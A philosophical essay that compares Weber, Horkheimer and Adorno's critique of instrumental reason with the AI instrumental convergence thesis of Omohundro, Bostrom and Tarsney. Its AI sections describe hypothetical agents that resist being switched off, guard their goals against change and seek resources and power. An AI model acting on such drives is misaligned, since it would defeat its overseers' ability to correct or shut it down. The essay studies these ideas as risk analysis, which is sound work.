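# Critical theory's case against instrumental reason and the thesis of instrumental convergence

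## What are the two arguments, and why compare them?

Instrumental reason is reason used only to find effective means to ends that it does not itself assess. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality*, a woman who has decided to give up smoking concludes that she should stop buying cigarettes and see less of her friends who smoke. Suppose that she wants to quit for the sake of her health. If she wants health for its own sake, it is her final goal, also called an end. Quitting and avoiding smokers are instrumental goals, which she pursues because they help her to reach something else. Her reasoning does not address whether health is worth wanting, and a poisoner could reason in the same way about how to kill someone. Way points out that this makes it awkward to state a rule for such reasoning, since people ought not to take the means to their ends when the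 means would be wicked or crazy.

Two groups of writers have found a danger in instrumental reasoning. Max Weber, Max Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno wrote about modern Western society in the first half of the twentieth century. Since about 2007, the second group has written about artificial intelligence systems, most of which do not yet exist. Both groups conclude that such reasoning leads to self-preservation and the pursuit of power, but it is less obvious whether they reach that conclusion by the same argument.

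### The critical theorists

Weber (1864–1920) was one of the founders of sociology. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05) and the posthumous *Economy and Society*, he traced how calculation and procedure came to govern more and more of Western life, a process he called rationalization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007), readers commonly take the "iron cage" at the end of the first book as a sign that he was fatalistic about this process and the loss of freedom and meaning it leads to. Weber did not think science could help. In *Weber, Max (1864–1920)*, Turner and Factor (1998) write that he thought people could not learn from science how to live, and that he saw politics as a choice between warring gods.

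Horkheimer (1895–1973) accepted much of this description but rejected the resignation that went with it. He became director of the Institute of Social Research in Frankfurt in 1930. The Gestapo seized its building in 1933, and Horkheimer moved first to Geneva and then to New York, where Columbia University housed the Institute. He and his colleagues called their work critical theory, meaning social theory that aims to expose and help end the conditions that make people suffer. Adorno (1903–1969), a philosopher from Frankfurt, was his closest collaborator in the 1940s. *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (Horkheimer and Adorno, 1947), long stretches of which the two men dictated together near Los Angeles, tries to explain why humanity "is sinking into a new kind of barbarism". Horkheimer's *Eclipse of Reason*, which grew out of lectures at Columbia, appeared in the same year.

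Their argument is roughly this. Modern people have come to think of reason as the skill of finding efficient means, and no longer believe that anyone can discover by reasoning which ends are worth pursuing. Ends therefore come from taste or from the interests of whoever is strong. Self-preservation, whether of a single person or of the community that person depends on, survives as an end because hardly anyone thinks to question it. It requires control over nature and other people, which instrumental reason is well suited to supply. In time people pursue control for its own sake, and wear down the life they wanted it to protect.

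In his wartime essay *The End of Reason* (1941), Horkheimer remarked that when dictators appeal to reason, they mean that they have the most tanks, that they were rational enough to build them, and that others should be rational enough to give way. Yet he and Adorno did not oppose reason itself. They wrote that they had no doubt that freedom in society is "inseparable from enlightenment thinking". They objected that reason had been reduced to one of its uses, which Horkheimer called subjective reason, at the expense of an older "objective" reason that was supposed to judge ends as well as means.

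### The AI researchers

In the newer literature, an agent is very roughly a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives this description in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), and adds that it is a matter of debate whether every sufficiently capable AI system must be an agent.

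A capable agent is good at finding means to its final goal, but this skill doesn't determine what the goal is. The same few things help with a great many final goals, including continuing to exist and having more resources. An agent skilled enough to recognise this has a reason to pursue those things even if its designers never gave it a desire for them. That pursuit can bring it into conflict with people, who may want to switch it off and who hold resources it could use.

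The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His favourite example is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is turned off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this reasoning, while adults at his lectures stood up red in the face to dispute it.

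Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied the terms most people now use. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) separated two claims that Omohundro had not distinguished. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, a few instrumental goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom named five: self-preservation, the protection of one's final goals from change, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He observed that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, even though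 doing so serves most of the purposes a person in a modern society is likely to have.

Tarsney groups most of these instrumental goals under power, because an agent that no longer exists has no power to achieve anything, and one with more resources or information has more power. He thinks there is "an element of truth" in the claim that agents will pursue power by default, but doubts that anyone can predict much from it. Other philosophers are more sceptical, and the existing theorems about power-seeking depend on fairly specific assumptions about an agent's goals and surroundings.

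### Utility and expected utility

Researchers who want to make the second argument exact usually use decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. They describe an agent's final goals by a utility function, a numerical scale that represents how the agent ranks outcomes and gambles over them. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes that option. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility.

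The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. She puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Carrying the umbrella keeps her dry but is a nuisance, so she gives it a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Walking in the dry without it has a utility of 10, and getting wet has a utility of 0. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 8 and 2, she would still rank the outcomes in the same order. But taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it would have 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. A utility function has to record how much better one outcome is than another, because the order alone does not determine what to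 do under uncertainty.

The calculation starts from the numbers 5, 10 and 0 without evaluating them, and that omission matters more here than what the calculation contains. A walker who loved getting soaked would have different numbers and could be just as rational. The numbers need not be selfish, either. A parent may prefer to die rather than let a child die, and the theory can represent that preference like any other. Tarsney makes the same observation about artificial agents, for whom expected-utility maximisation "is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes". This is instrumental reason in mathematical form, and decision theorists acknowledge this. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion encyclopedia entry on the rivals of expected utility theory, describes expected utility theory as "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality".

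### How far the likeness goes

In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) wrote that subjective reason is ultimately "the ability to calculate probabilities" and so to fit the right means to a given end. Sixty-five years later, Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The two men described nearly the same faculty, though they had opposite feelings about it, and they associated it with similar pursuits. Horkheimer thought that people had come to value reason solely for "its role in the domination of men and nature", and that they took self-preservation for granted as the measure of a reasonable aim. Bostrom's list of instrumental goals begins with self-preservation and ends with unlimited resources.

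Beyond that, the two arguments have less in common. Horkheimer and Adorno were diagnosing a civilisation. Their evidence runs from Homer's *Odyssey* to American film and radio, and they describe people living under particular institutions. In a passage of *Eclipse of Reason* reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, Horkheimer wrote that the individual can preserve himself only by adjusting to whatever the preservation of "the system" requires. The chess robot's reasoning involves no such system. Bostrom's claim covers all possible agents, and he supports it with arguments about usefulness rather than history. A happy, peaceful society that had not lost sight of its ends would be strong evidence against Horkheimer and Adorno's argument, but it would not affect Bostrom's thesis.

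The two claims also differ in how long they are supposed to hold. When *Dialectic of Enlightenment* was reissued in 1969, Horkheimer and Adorno warned that they no longer stood by everything in it, and that a theory like theirs ties truth to its time. Bostrom's thesis is about possible agents, so if it is true now, it was also true in Homer's day.

Several recent writers have returned to older philosophy with AI in mind. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, takes as an epigraph Horkheimer and Adorno's remark that thought has come to ape the machine it produced. *AI Sprints* (2025) applies the Frankfurt critique to scholarship done with language models, raising the concern that researchers will favour whatever kinds of knowledge they can quantify. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) addresses the instrumental goals of AI systems, but it draws on Aristotle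 rather than the Frankfurt School, and proposes treating such goals as built-in features of complex artefacts that people must manage. This interest does not show that the comparison is worthwhile, and the likeness between the two arguments may be only verbal. It would be worthwhile if the older argument contributed something that the newer one cannot provide alone, and there are four contributions it might make.

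### What the older argument could add

Critical theory could supply a missing premise. Tarsney shows that convergence by itself does not yield a catastrophe. The argument also needs three other premises: the orthogonality thesis, the claim that it is hard to be sure an agent has the goals its makers intended, and the claim that a superhuman agent which values power would be a grave danger. Bostrom's definition of intelligence already includes one obvious candidate for a further premise, that reason confined to means cannot correct a bad end, so a machine will not outgrow a foolish goal by becoming cleverer. He considers a man, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom allows that such a man may plan impeccably and still lack some sensitivity to "objective reason", a phrase Horkheimer also used and which Bostrom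 puts in quotation marks. Critical theory would therefore have to contribute a different premise.

Comparing the two arguments is more useful where their predictions differ, because a differing prediction could turn out to be wrong. Bostrom argues that an agent has a strong reason to keep its final goal, since a machine whose goal is to make paperclips will make fewer of them if someone changes that goal. Power remains a means to making paperclips. Horkheimer and Adorno expected the reverse in human history, "the enthronement of the means as the end". Horkheimer's example in *The End of Reason* is work, which people once did for salvation and later for its own sake, as they came to seek profit for profit's sake. If something similar happened in artificial agents, an agent left to run for a long time would still pursue resources after its original goal had faded, whereas Bostrom's account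 suggests it would still have that goal.

Neither the orthogonality thesis nor the convergence thesis explains why anyone would build a dangerous agent. Bostrom claims only that his sand-counting agent is possible. Tarsney argues briefly, on economic grounds, that people will probably choose to build systems that carry out complex plans on their own, because such systems can replace human labour. Horkheimer and Adorno answer a similar question at greater length. They thought that a society which prizes calculation and usefulness above everything else will shape its technology and its people accordingly. Such an explanation would have to account for something that the prospect of profit leaves unclear, such as why developers might keep building agents they believe to be dangerous.

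The last possibility is a standard for judging these agents. Bostrom sets aside whether an agent's behaviour is morally justified, because he wants to know what such systems would do, and he describes the danger in terms of harm to human interests. A follower of Horkheimer might add that something is wrong with an intelligence that never examines its ends, even if nobody gets hurt. But this critic would then have to explain which ends survive examination, and Horkheimer grew less willing to do so over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer*, he held in notes from the late 1960s that nobody can form a positive conception of the good, and that one can define it only as the attempt to abolish evil. We can use that definition to condemn a machine that causes suffering, but it is much harder to see how we could use it to condemn one that covers an uninhabited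 planet with paperclips.

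## What did Weber and Horkheimer say is wrong with reasoning only about means?

Horkheimer found it hard to say which ends survive examination, as Weber had a generation earlier. Weber thought that no science could settle the question, and he studied what happens to a society whose members get better at everything except choosing their ultimate values. Horkheimer adopted much of this description of modern life but blamed Weber for accepting it too calmly.

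### Weber's four types of action

In the opening chapter of *Economy and Society*, Weber sorted social action, meaning behaviour that has a meaning for the person doing it and takes other people into account, into four types. Traditional action follows ingrained habit. Affectual action comes from the emotion of the moment, as when someone hits back at an insult. The other two types are rational. People act with purposive rationality (*Zweckrationalität*) when they choose an action by weighing ends, means and side effects. They act with value rationality (*Wertrationalität*) when they act for a value they hold to be binding whatever the outcome, such as duty, honour, beauty or a religious call.

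A conscript is purposively rational if he compares the risks of the trenches and a munitions factory, then takes a factory job to stay out of the trenches. A pacifist who refuses to serve at all, knowing that this will save nobody and lead to prison, is value-rational. Most real conduct mixes the types, so the same pacifist may still weigh the choice of a lawyer carefully.

Purposive rationality is a little broader than instrumental reason. A purposively rational person looks for means to her ends, but she also considers what else those means will bring about and weighs her possible ends against each other. Weber described two ways she might weigh them. She can let some value decide, in which case only her choice of means is purposively rational. Or she can treat her ends as given wants, rank them by urgency and satisfy the most pressing first, which Weber compared to the economists' principle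 of marginal utility. Relying on a value leaves open whether that value is justified, and ranking her wants doesn't tell her whether any of them is worth satisfying.

Weber wrote that value rationality is always irrational from the standpoint of purposive rationality. The more absolute the value, the more irrational the action, because someone devoted to an absolute value pays less attention to consequences. He did not mean this as a criticism. In a note to *The Protestant Ethic*, he remarked that nothing is irrational in itself, only from a particular point of view. A religious life is irrational to an unbeliever, and an ascetic life to someone who lives for pleasure. He did not think anyone could determine by reasoning which point of view to adopt.

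### Books that balance

Weber drew a related distinction for whole economies. An economy's formal rationality is the extent to which people can and do calculate in numbers before they act. Its substantive rationality is how well it supplies a given group of people with goods, judged by some standard of value. Weber put no limit on which standards could be used. One can ask whether an economy feeds everyone equally, can support an army, or lets noblemen live as noblemen should, and the answers can differ.

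His model of formal rationality is capital accounting. The owners of a firm put a money value on all its assets at the start and end of a year and compare the two. Suppose they begin with assets worth 500,000 marks and end with 540,000, having neither put money in nor taken any out. Their profit is 8 per cent. An accountant can tell from these figures whether the year went well for the owners and whether they would have done better to invest elsewhere, but not whether the firm bakes bread or distils brandy for men whose families are short of bread. The calculation is the same either way, and her job requires her to keep her opinion of brandy out of it.

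Profit may show that a firm makes something people want, as defenders of markets argue, but Weber replied that production for profit responds to demand backed by money, which is different from need. A rich man who wants a third carriage can outbid a poor family that wants milk. How far formal and substantive rationality diverge therefore depends on who has the money, and Weber did not think they always do. By the standard of providing a bare minimum for as many people as possible, he thought the two had coincided fairly well in the decades before he wrote. But he also listed the conditions under which capital accounting works best, including that workers own none of the means of production and that owners may hire and direct them as they see fit. He counted this subjection of the workers as a further substantive irrationality of the modern economy.

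Accounting isn't a mistake, but according to Weber it cannot supply the standard needed to judge whether a firm's output is good for people. The owners could add a column for the harm that brandy does, but somebody would first have to decide how many marks to deduct for a ruined family.

### From salvation to acquisition

*The Protestant Ethic* is about how people came to treat profit as an end. Weber began with the Calvinist doctrine of predestination, according to which God decided before the creation whom he would save, and nothing anyone does can change the decision. Work therefore could not earn salvation, but believers badly wanted a sign that they were among the chosen. Their pastors told them that they had a duty to believe they were, and that tireless work in an occupation was the best means of driving off doubt.

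The same pastors condemned luxury and idleness. A merchant who worked hard but could not in good conscience spend his profits could do little with them except reinvest them. Fortunes grew, and the wealth then weakened the faith that had helped to produce it, as John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, complained of his own followers. By the middle of the eighteenth century, when Benjamin Franklin was advising young tradesmen that time is money, the habits remained but the theology had almost gone. Weber found in Franklin's advice an ethic in which making money was the purpose of people's lives and no longer a way to meet their needs. He observed that this looks like a reversal of the natural order to anyone who has not grown up with it.

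Competition spread these habits as well as conviction. Weber described a typical textile trade in which the merchants kept short hours, got on well with their competitors and made a comfortable living. Then a young man from one of the merchant families went into the country, picked his weavers with care, supervised them closely, cut his prices and called on customers himself. The other merchants had to do the same or go out of business, whether or not they were Calvinists or even wanted to be rich.

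At the end of *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, Weber wrote that the Puritans wanted to work in a calling, whereas we have to. The Puritan minister Richard Baxter had written that care for worldly goods should lie on a saint's shoulders like a light cloak, which he could throw off at any moment. Weber wrote that fate had turned this cloak into an "iron cage". That phrase comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's 1930 English translation. Weber's own words, *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, mean something closer to a casing as hard as steel, which suggests a shell that people have grown into more than a prison.

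Historians have disputed for more than a century whether Protestantism had nearly as much effect as Weber claimed. Even if he was wrong about the origin, he could be right about the cage, because a firm with competitors has to seek profit whatever its founder believed. But if he is right about the cage, bad reasoning is only part of the trouble. People inside it may see that acquisition is not worth their lives and still be unable to act on this individually. Teaching every merchant to judge ends would not by itself remove the pressure from competitors who cut their prices.

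### What science can say about ends

Weber put the philosophical side of his view most plainly in "Science as a Vocation", a lecture he gave to students in Munich in 1917. He used the example of doctors, who know how to prolong life and assume that it is worth prolonging. They will keep a dying man alive even if he begs them to stop and his relatives agree with him. But their medical training gives them no special knowledge of whether life is worth living or when it stops being so.

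Weber thought reason could do more than this example suggests. A teacher can tell students which means an end requires, so that they can ask themselves whether they are willing to use them. She can point out side effects and show that two of their aims conflict. She can also trace a practical opinion back to the ultimate convictions it follows from and show which other convictions it conflicts with. Weber considered this a moral service because it makes people account to themselves for what they are doing. Someone who has been through it may well give up an end after learning what pursuing it involves.

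Once all of this is done, people may still disagree about ultimate values, and Weber thought argument could not settle that disagreement. In the Sermon on the Mount, Jesus tells people not to resist evil. An ethic of worldly dignity tells them to resist it, or else share the blame when it wins. Weber said each person has to decide which of these is God for them and which is the devil.

Weber's evidence consists largely of cases like this one, in which well-informed people disagree and no experiment would help them. Such cases are good evidence that the empirical sciences cannot settle disputes about ultimate values, which few people would deny. But to conclude that no reasoning can settle them, one must also assume that reasoning outside the sciences never makes progress. Weber came close to assuming this, and much of *Eclipse of Reason* is about how the assumption came to seem obvious.

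### Horkheimer's argument in *Eclipse of Reason*

Horkheimer gave the lectures behind the book in February and March 1944. Schmidt (2007), in *The Eclipse of Reason and the End of the Frankfurt School*, describes an opening passage that Horkheimer later cut. In it, he told his audience that European socialists had once contrasted rationality with the anarchy of the free market, but that rationality had since spread through human life much further than they had foreseen, creating a new problem. Horkheimer was partly correcting himself. In the 1930s, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he had blamed suffering on capitalism's irrational organisation of society and supposed that a more rational arrangement would cure it. By the 1940s he was criticising rationality itself, so he had to specify which kind he meant.

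The argument that Horkheimer makes in the first chapter, "Means and Ends", runs roughly as follows.

1. People have used the word "reason" for two things. Subjective reason is a faculty of the mind, with which people classify, infer and fit means to purposes that they take for granted. Objective reason is an order in reality itself, which people can come to know and by which they can measure their purposes.
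2. Modern people recognise only subjective reason. When they call something reasonable, they mean that it is good for something else.
3. On this view, reason can rank one aim above another only if both serve a third aim. In that case it is ranking them as means.
4. Reason therefore cannot rank final goals, which become matters of "choice and predilection".
5. Justice, equality, happiness and tolerance remain as aims and keep some of their prestige, but they lose the support that reason used to give them. Horkheimer calls this process the formalization of reason.
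6. Democracy loses that support as well, and comes to depend on whatever people take their interests to be. If powerful economic groups then find it useful to abolish majority rule, nobody can raise an objection founded on reason. Only a danger to their own interests could give these groups a reason to hold back.

Horkheimer illustrates subjective reason with a driver in traffic court. When the judge asks whether his driving was reasonable, she wants to know whether he did what he could to protect lives and property and to obey the law. She takes for granted that life, property and the law deserve protection. Taking some ends for granted is fine on most occasions, including a traffic hearing, but Horkheimer objects that there is no longer any other setting in which to question them. He adds that in everyday speech, a reasonable person is mostly someone who is not being obstinate.

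Horkheimer uses "objective reason" in two senses. It can mean an order in reality that requires a certain way of acting, or a person's ability to grasp that order. Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists all believed in such an order and judged a life by how well it fitted that order. They saw subjective reason, which calculates means, as a limited part of a larger rationality, and Plato tried to prove in the *Republic* that a person who lives by this larger rationality will also be happy. When a child is about to drown or a population is starving, Horkheimer writes, the situation itself calls for help, whatever the onlooker wants.

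He adds that each of these situations is only a segment of reality, and that one may have to neglect it because some more comprehensive structure requires something else. This qualification is sensible, since nobody can answer every call for help. But it limits what the example of the child can show. We would need to know the more comprehensive structure before we could say when to leave a call unanswered, and philosophers have never been able to agree on what that structure is.

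The argument depends on its third step. Suppose that a town can afford a hospital or a concert hall, but not both. If the councillors only want to attract new residents, they can find out which would attract more. But if they value health and music for their own sake, they cannot use subjective reason to compare the two. People will still have opinions, but according to Horkheimer, saying that justice is better in itself than injustice now sounds as empty as saying that one colour is lovelier than another.

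### How reason became formal

Horkheimer thought that reasoning itself, rather than any outside force, had made reason subjective. Greek philosophers used argument to attack myths as human inventions, relying on concepts that they took to be true. Plato's eternal ideas took the place of the gods, and later thinkers applied the same criticism to those ideas. The philosophers of the Enlightenment attacked religion in the name of reason, but in a passage from the book that Shea (2021) quotes in *Postmetaphysical Conundrums*, Horkheimer concludes that what they killed in the end "was not the church but metaphysics". Religion survived in a separate sphere, but people lost the belief that reason could discover how to live.

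Horkheimer's best case study is Voltaire. In *Reason Against Itself*, a lecture to American philosophers in December 1946, he says Voltaire wanted philosophy to consist of well-observed physics and the practical trades, but also believed that God had given human beings a universal principle of morality, as he gave feathers to birds. Voltaire took his theory of knowledge from John Locke, who denied that people are born with any ideas, so he had no basis for the second belief. Anyone who applied his method consistently would class the moral principle with the superstitions he was fighting. Horkheimer thought that this had since happened. A modern scholar who protests against how others use his findings "speaks as a citizen, not as a scientist", and cannot assume that the idea of truth he uses in his work applies to his protest. Weber would have agreed with this but not been alarmed, since he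 told his students that professors should not preach from the lectern.

On Horkheimer's account, people also come to treat concepts as labour-saving abbreviations for sets of facts, and to see any other use of them as superstition. He compares subjective reason to a razor blade sharpened too often, because it loses the power to discover anything new. This claim about how well reason works could be false even if everything he says about ends is true. People who reason only about means have kept making discoveries at a good rate since 1947.

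### The charge against Weber

In a footnote to the third step, Horkheimer denies that his distinction between subjective and objective reason is the same as the one Weber's school draws between functional and substantial rationality, though the two look rather alike. Weber, he says, "adhered so definitely to the subjectivistic trend" that he recognised no rationality, not even a substantial one, by which a person could tell one end from another. If our ultimate decisions are irrational from the start, substantial reason can only relate things to those decisions, which makes it functional too. Horkheimer credits Weber and his followers for their account of bureaucracy, but he calls Weber's pessimism a "stepping-stone" towards philosophers giving up the attempt to say what human beings should aim at.

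Horkheimer's description of Weber is largely accurate. Weber held that judging an economy's substantive rationality requires a standard, but he offered no way to choose between standards such as equality and military strength. The charge is less fair to Weber's view in "Science as a Vocation", where he thought a good teacher could talk someone out of an end by showing what it involved. The charge also doesn't refute Weber's claim that reason cannot choose between ultimate values. Horkheimer replies that making this claim means giving up on reason's highest task, but Weber was right to give up on it if that task is impossible.

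### Does the argument work?

The second of Horkheimer's steps is a claim about what modern people believe, and the remaining four follow if that belief is true. So the argument does not show that nobody can judge ends, and Horkheimer did not want it to. He hoped readers would recoil from the sixth step and go back to look for the mistake.

Horkheimer's history of reason does not settle the question either. He writes that at a certain point thinking either became incapable of conceiving an objective order or began to reject it as a delusion. People would have lost an ability in the first case and shed an illusion in the second, but in both a historian would record that they once appealed to an objective order and later stopped. To tell which happened, we need an independent argument about whether ends can be reasonable in themselves.

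The drowning child comes closest to being such an argument. Most people feel that the child's situation, and not some preference of their own, requires them to act. A subjectivist can explain this feeling by saying that nearly everyone cares whether children drown, and that people easily mistake such a widely shared concern for a feature of the situation. To answer this, Horkheimer would have to insist that an onlooker who does not care at all is failing to see something that is there. Many readers would agree with him. A subjectivist would say that the onlooker is callous but may see everything there is to see, and the example gives neither side a way to convince the other.

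Early reviewers also questioned who holds the view described in the second step. Horkheimer had counted the American pragmatists, of whom John Dewey was the most eminent, among the subjectivists. According to Schmidt, Horkheimer knew little about pragmatism when he gave the lectures and read up on it only for the revision. John Everett, a philosopher at Columbia, objected in his review that Dewey had a well-developed social philosophy founded on an ethic of self-realization. If Everett is right, a thinker can reject eternal truths about the good and still criticise ends in a disciplined way.

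Weber's lecture suggests how. Even on a strictly subjective view, reasoning can show that an aim is impossible, conflicts with a person's other aims, or depends on a mistake of fact. If a shopkeeper supports a would-be dictator because he believes that elections caused the slump, an economist could talk him out of it without mentioning an objective order. The fourth step ought therefore to say that reason cannot rank the final goals that remain once it has corrected all such errors. There are fewer of these than Horkheimer's wording suggests, though nobody knows how many fewer. A dictatorship, for example, is seldom a final goal. People want one for the sake of order, money or revenge, and whether they will get these things is a question about means.

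Horkheimer says that when democracy has lost its philosophical basis, only people who gain nothing from a dictatorship have rational grounds for calling it bad. This does not follow from the earlier steps of his argument. A banker who would make money under a dictatorship might also want her neighbours to be free. Their freedom is then one of her ends, and it is subjectively rational for her to oppose the dictator, just as it would be for a greedier banker to support him. Horkheimer's conclusion requires the further premise that people who stop judging ends will be left with no ends except their own advantage. He believed this because he thought self-preservation was the hidden end of subjective reason, but it needs a separate argument.

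Even without that addition, the example shows that a subjectivist can give a backer of the dictatorship no reason to stop if he cares only about his own gain, has his facts right and is likely to succeed. A believer in objective reason would at least be entitled to tell him that he is wrong in a sense that does not depend on who is speaking. It is harder to say what good this would do, since the backer would still have his money and his plans, and Horkheimer himself concedes that reason "has never really directed social reality".

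The value of that right affects whether the argument refutes subjectivism or only shows that it has bad effects. A belief's bad effects are not evidence that it is false. If subjectivism leaves citizens with nothing to say in defence of democracy, that is a reason to regret its spread, and perhaps to keep quiet about it. A subjectivist could accept the whole sixth step and conclude that democrats should rely on good institutions and strong feelings.

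The argument is better read as saying that some consequences are so hard to believe that they count against any theory that has them. If a theory implies that nothing is wrong with a death camp except that some people dislike it, a reader may be more certain that this is false than that the theory is true, and may reasonably reject the theory. Horkheimer argues this way against Bertrand Russell, who had written that he could find no property in ethical judgments analogous to truth, and also that he would see what is horrible as horrible. Horkheimer congratulates him on "the courage of inconsistency" and says that a consistent Russell would have to regard the evil he sees as an illusion.

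Russell was not obviously being inconsistent. He could be horrified by cruelty, and fight it, without believing that he was perceiving a fact. Evil would be an illusion only if he had claimed to perceive something that wasn't there, and he made no such claim. So the argument should persuade readers who are already sure that cruelty is wrong for everyone, including those who enjoy it, and surer of this than of any theory about reason. That may well be most readers, but the argument gives others no reason to agree.

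Glenn Negley, a Duke University philosopher who reviewed the book harshly, objected to the example in another way. He denied that neutral, formal reason was at the service of "the most diabolical social forces", and cited a report on science in the Third Reich which, Schmidt relates, had found no studies of even routine interest that used unethical methods. This objection misses the point, because the engineers of what Horkheimer called "the murder factories" could do their work well by ordinary methods, and no engineering standard counted against it. Horkheimer's observation here is the same as Weber's about the books that balance, and it holds whether or not anyone can discover objective ends.

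### Why Horkheimer did not go back to objective reason

Horkheimer spent a good part of his second chapter, "Conflicting Panaceas", arguing against the neo-Thomists, who followed the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas. In the 1940s they were proposing something like a return to objective reason, which seems to be the remedy if objective reason can judge ends and subjective reason cannot. Horkheimer's objections go back to the 1930s.

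Horkheimer did not believe that the old systems were true. Near the end of *Eclipse of Reason*, in a passage Shea quotes, he says that systems such as Platonism seem "untenable" because they glorify an inexorable order of the universe and are therefore mythological. He had already argued against them in the 1930s. To know that there is an absolute order which makes demands on human beings, one would have to know the whole of reality, and nobody can, because human knowledge is unfinished and depends on the knower's time and place. He had even written that morality "does not admit of any grounding", whether by intuition or by argument, a claim Weber could have agreed with.

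Horkheimer also thought that objective reason had a bad political record. He wrote in the same years that rulers and their opponents have usually presented their demands as binding on everyone and founded in the nature of the world, rather than as their own wishes. This complicates the dictatorship example. A dictator whose subjects believe in an eternal order can tell them that it requires his rule, and they may find this more convincing than an appeal to his backers' interests. Horkheimer offers no evidence that societies which believed in objective reason were less tyrannical than others, and his earlier essays suggest that they were not.

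His most interesting reason concerns what happens when people try to revive a belief because they need it. In his 1946 lecture, Horkheimer said there was "no intellectual way back" to the old doctrines. Technical civilisation had broken the naive contact people once had with eternal principles. Politicians could still get the masses to accept such principles, but only by something like mass hypnosis, and the masses would then hold them fanatically. He had Germany in mind. Elsewhere he remarked that the harder people work to keep the letter of an old doctrine intact, the more they distort its original meaning, because truth develops through ideas that change and conflict.

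Horkheimer often described the bad effects of subjectivism, but he could not rest his case on them. Suppose a reader of his book concluded that society should believe in objective reason again because nothing else will prevent dictatorship. That reader would be treating the belief as a means, having judged the doctrine by subjective reason and adopted it for its usefulness without asking whether it is true. Horkheimer saw this problem. He told philosophers that most attempts to revive metaphysics unintentionally help to dissolve the concepts they are meant to save.

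Horkheimer instead proposed something more modest, which Shea describes as a double negation. Philosophers should show that systems presented as eternal belong to their own time, and they should compare the ideals a society professes with the way its members live. A critic can do this without a list of ultimate ends. If a government proclaims freedom and equality but most of its people have little of either, the critic can judge it by its own ideals. The method works less well where the ideals themselves are bad. If a government proclaims conquest and achieves it, the critic can't point to a gap between its ideals and its conduct, and this was the case Horkheimer had most reason to worry about.

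In a 1993 essay that Shea discusses, the philosopher Georg Lohmann put the difficulty as a dilemma. Either Horkheimer's criticism of subjective reason has a metaphysical basis, in which case his story about the end of metaphysics is false, or it has no basis, in which case it only expresses his dislike of the modern world. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Horkheimer's best-known successor, made a similar complaint about *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. Shea thinks that Horkheimer could have escaped the dilemma in the 1930s. He then treated the relief of suffering as an aim that needs no further justification, and his theories as working hypotheses that served this aim. But Shea argues that Horkheimer ended up with a metaphysics of his own in *Eclipse of Reason*. There he treated it as a timeless truth that concepts never fully match the things they stand for, and he condemned subjective reason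 because those who use it forget this.

The earlier position is easier to defend, but it has a drawback that Shea does not dwell on. A thinker who aims to relieve suffering and declines to justify that aim has done what Weber said everyone must do in the end, which is to choose an ultimate value without a rational justification for it. He can still criticise a society that causes needless misery, and most people will agree with him, but he can no longer say that Weber was wrong about reason.

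Arthur Murphy, who wrote the most generous of the early reviews, admired nearly everything in the book but asked where we are to find "a rational basis for the objective evaluation of social ends". He quoted a sentence in which Horkheimer seemed to answer this, and admitted that he didn't quite understand it, though he thought it meant something important. Horkheimer knew that something was missing. In December 1945, while turning the lectures into a book, he had written to his friend Friedrich Pollock that what mattered was "the development of a positive dialectical doctrine which has not yet been written". According to Schmidt, he and Adorno had planned to present it in a sequel to *Dialectic of Enlightenment* called "The Rescue of Enlightenment", but they left only a few notes.

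## Why did Horkheimer and Adorno expect the means to replace the end?

Horkheimer's warning about democracy in *Eclipse of Reason* depends on the premise that people who stop judging ends will care only about their own preservation. He had argued for this premise in *The End of Reason*, with help from Adorno. The Institute of Social Research's *Preface* (1941) to the journal issue containing that essay describes it and Adorno's essay on the economist Thorstein Veblen as products of a joint effort. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* they went further, arguing that people who live for self-preservation end up destroying what they wanted to preserve.

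Horkheimer and Adorno use "enlightenment" to mean the advance of thought in general, not only the eighteenth-century movement. In *The Concept of Enlightenment*, the first chapter of the book, they write that this advance has always aimed to free people from fear by making them masters. Because they define the term so broadly, their evidence can begin with Homer.

### The argument in steps

Horkheimer and Adorno distrusted philosophical systems and never set out their argument in order. What follows is a rough reconstruction from the essay and the book.

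1. Reason, as modern people understand it, cannot show that any end is worth pursuing.
2. People still need a standard for deciding what to do, and the only one they have left is self-preservation.
3. To preserve themselves, they have to control nature, other people and their own impulses.
4. Those impulses, such as the desires for pleasure, rest and company, are part of the life they are trying to preserve.
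5. So the more completely people control themselves, the less remains of that life.
6. They do not stop when this happens, because they have built their habits and institutions around control, and they have no other end by which to judge that it has gone too far.
7. Control, which they first wanted as a means, has then become their end.

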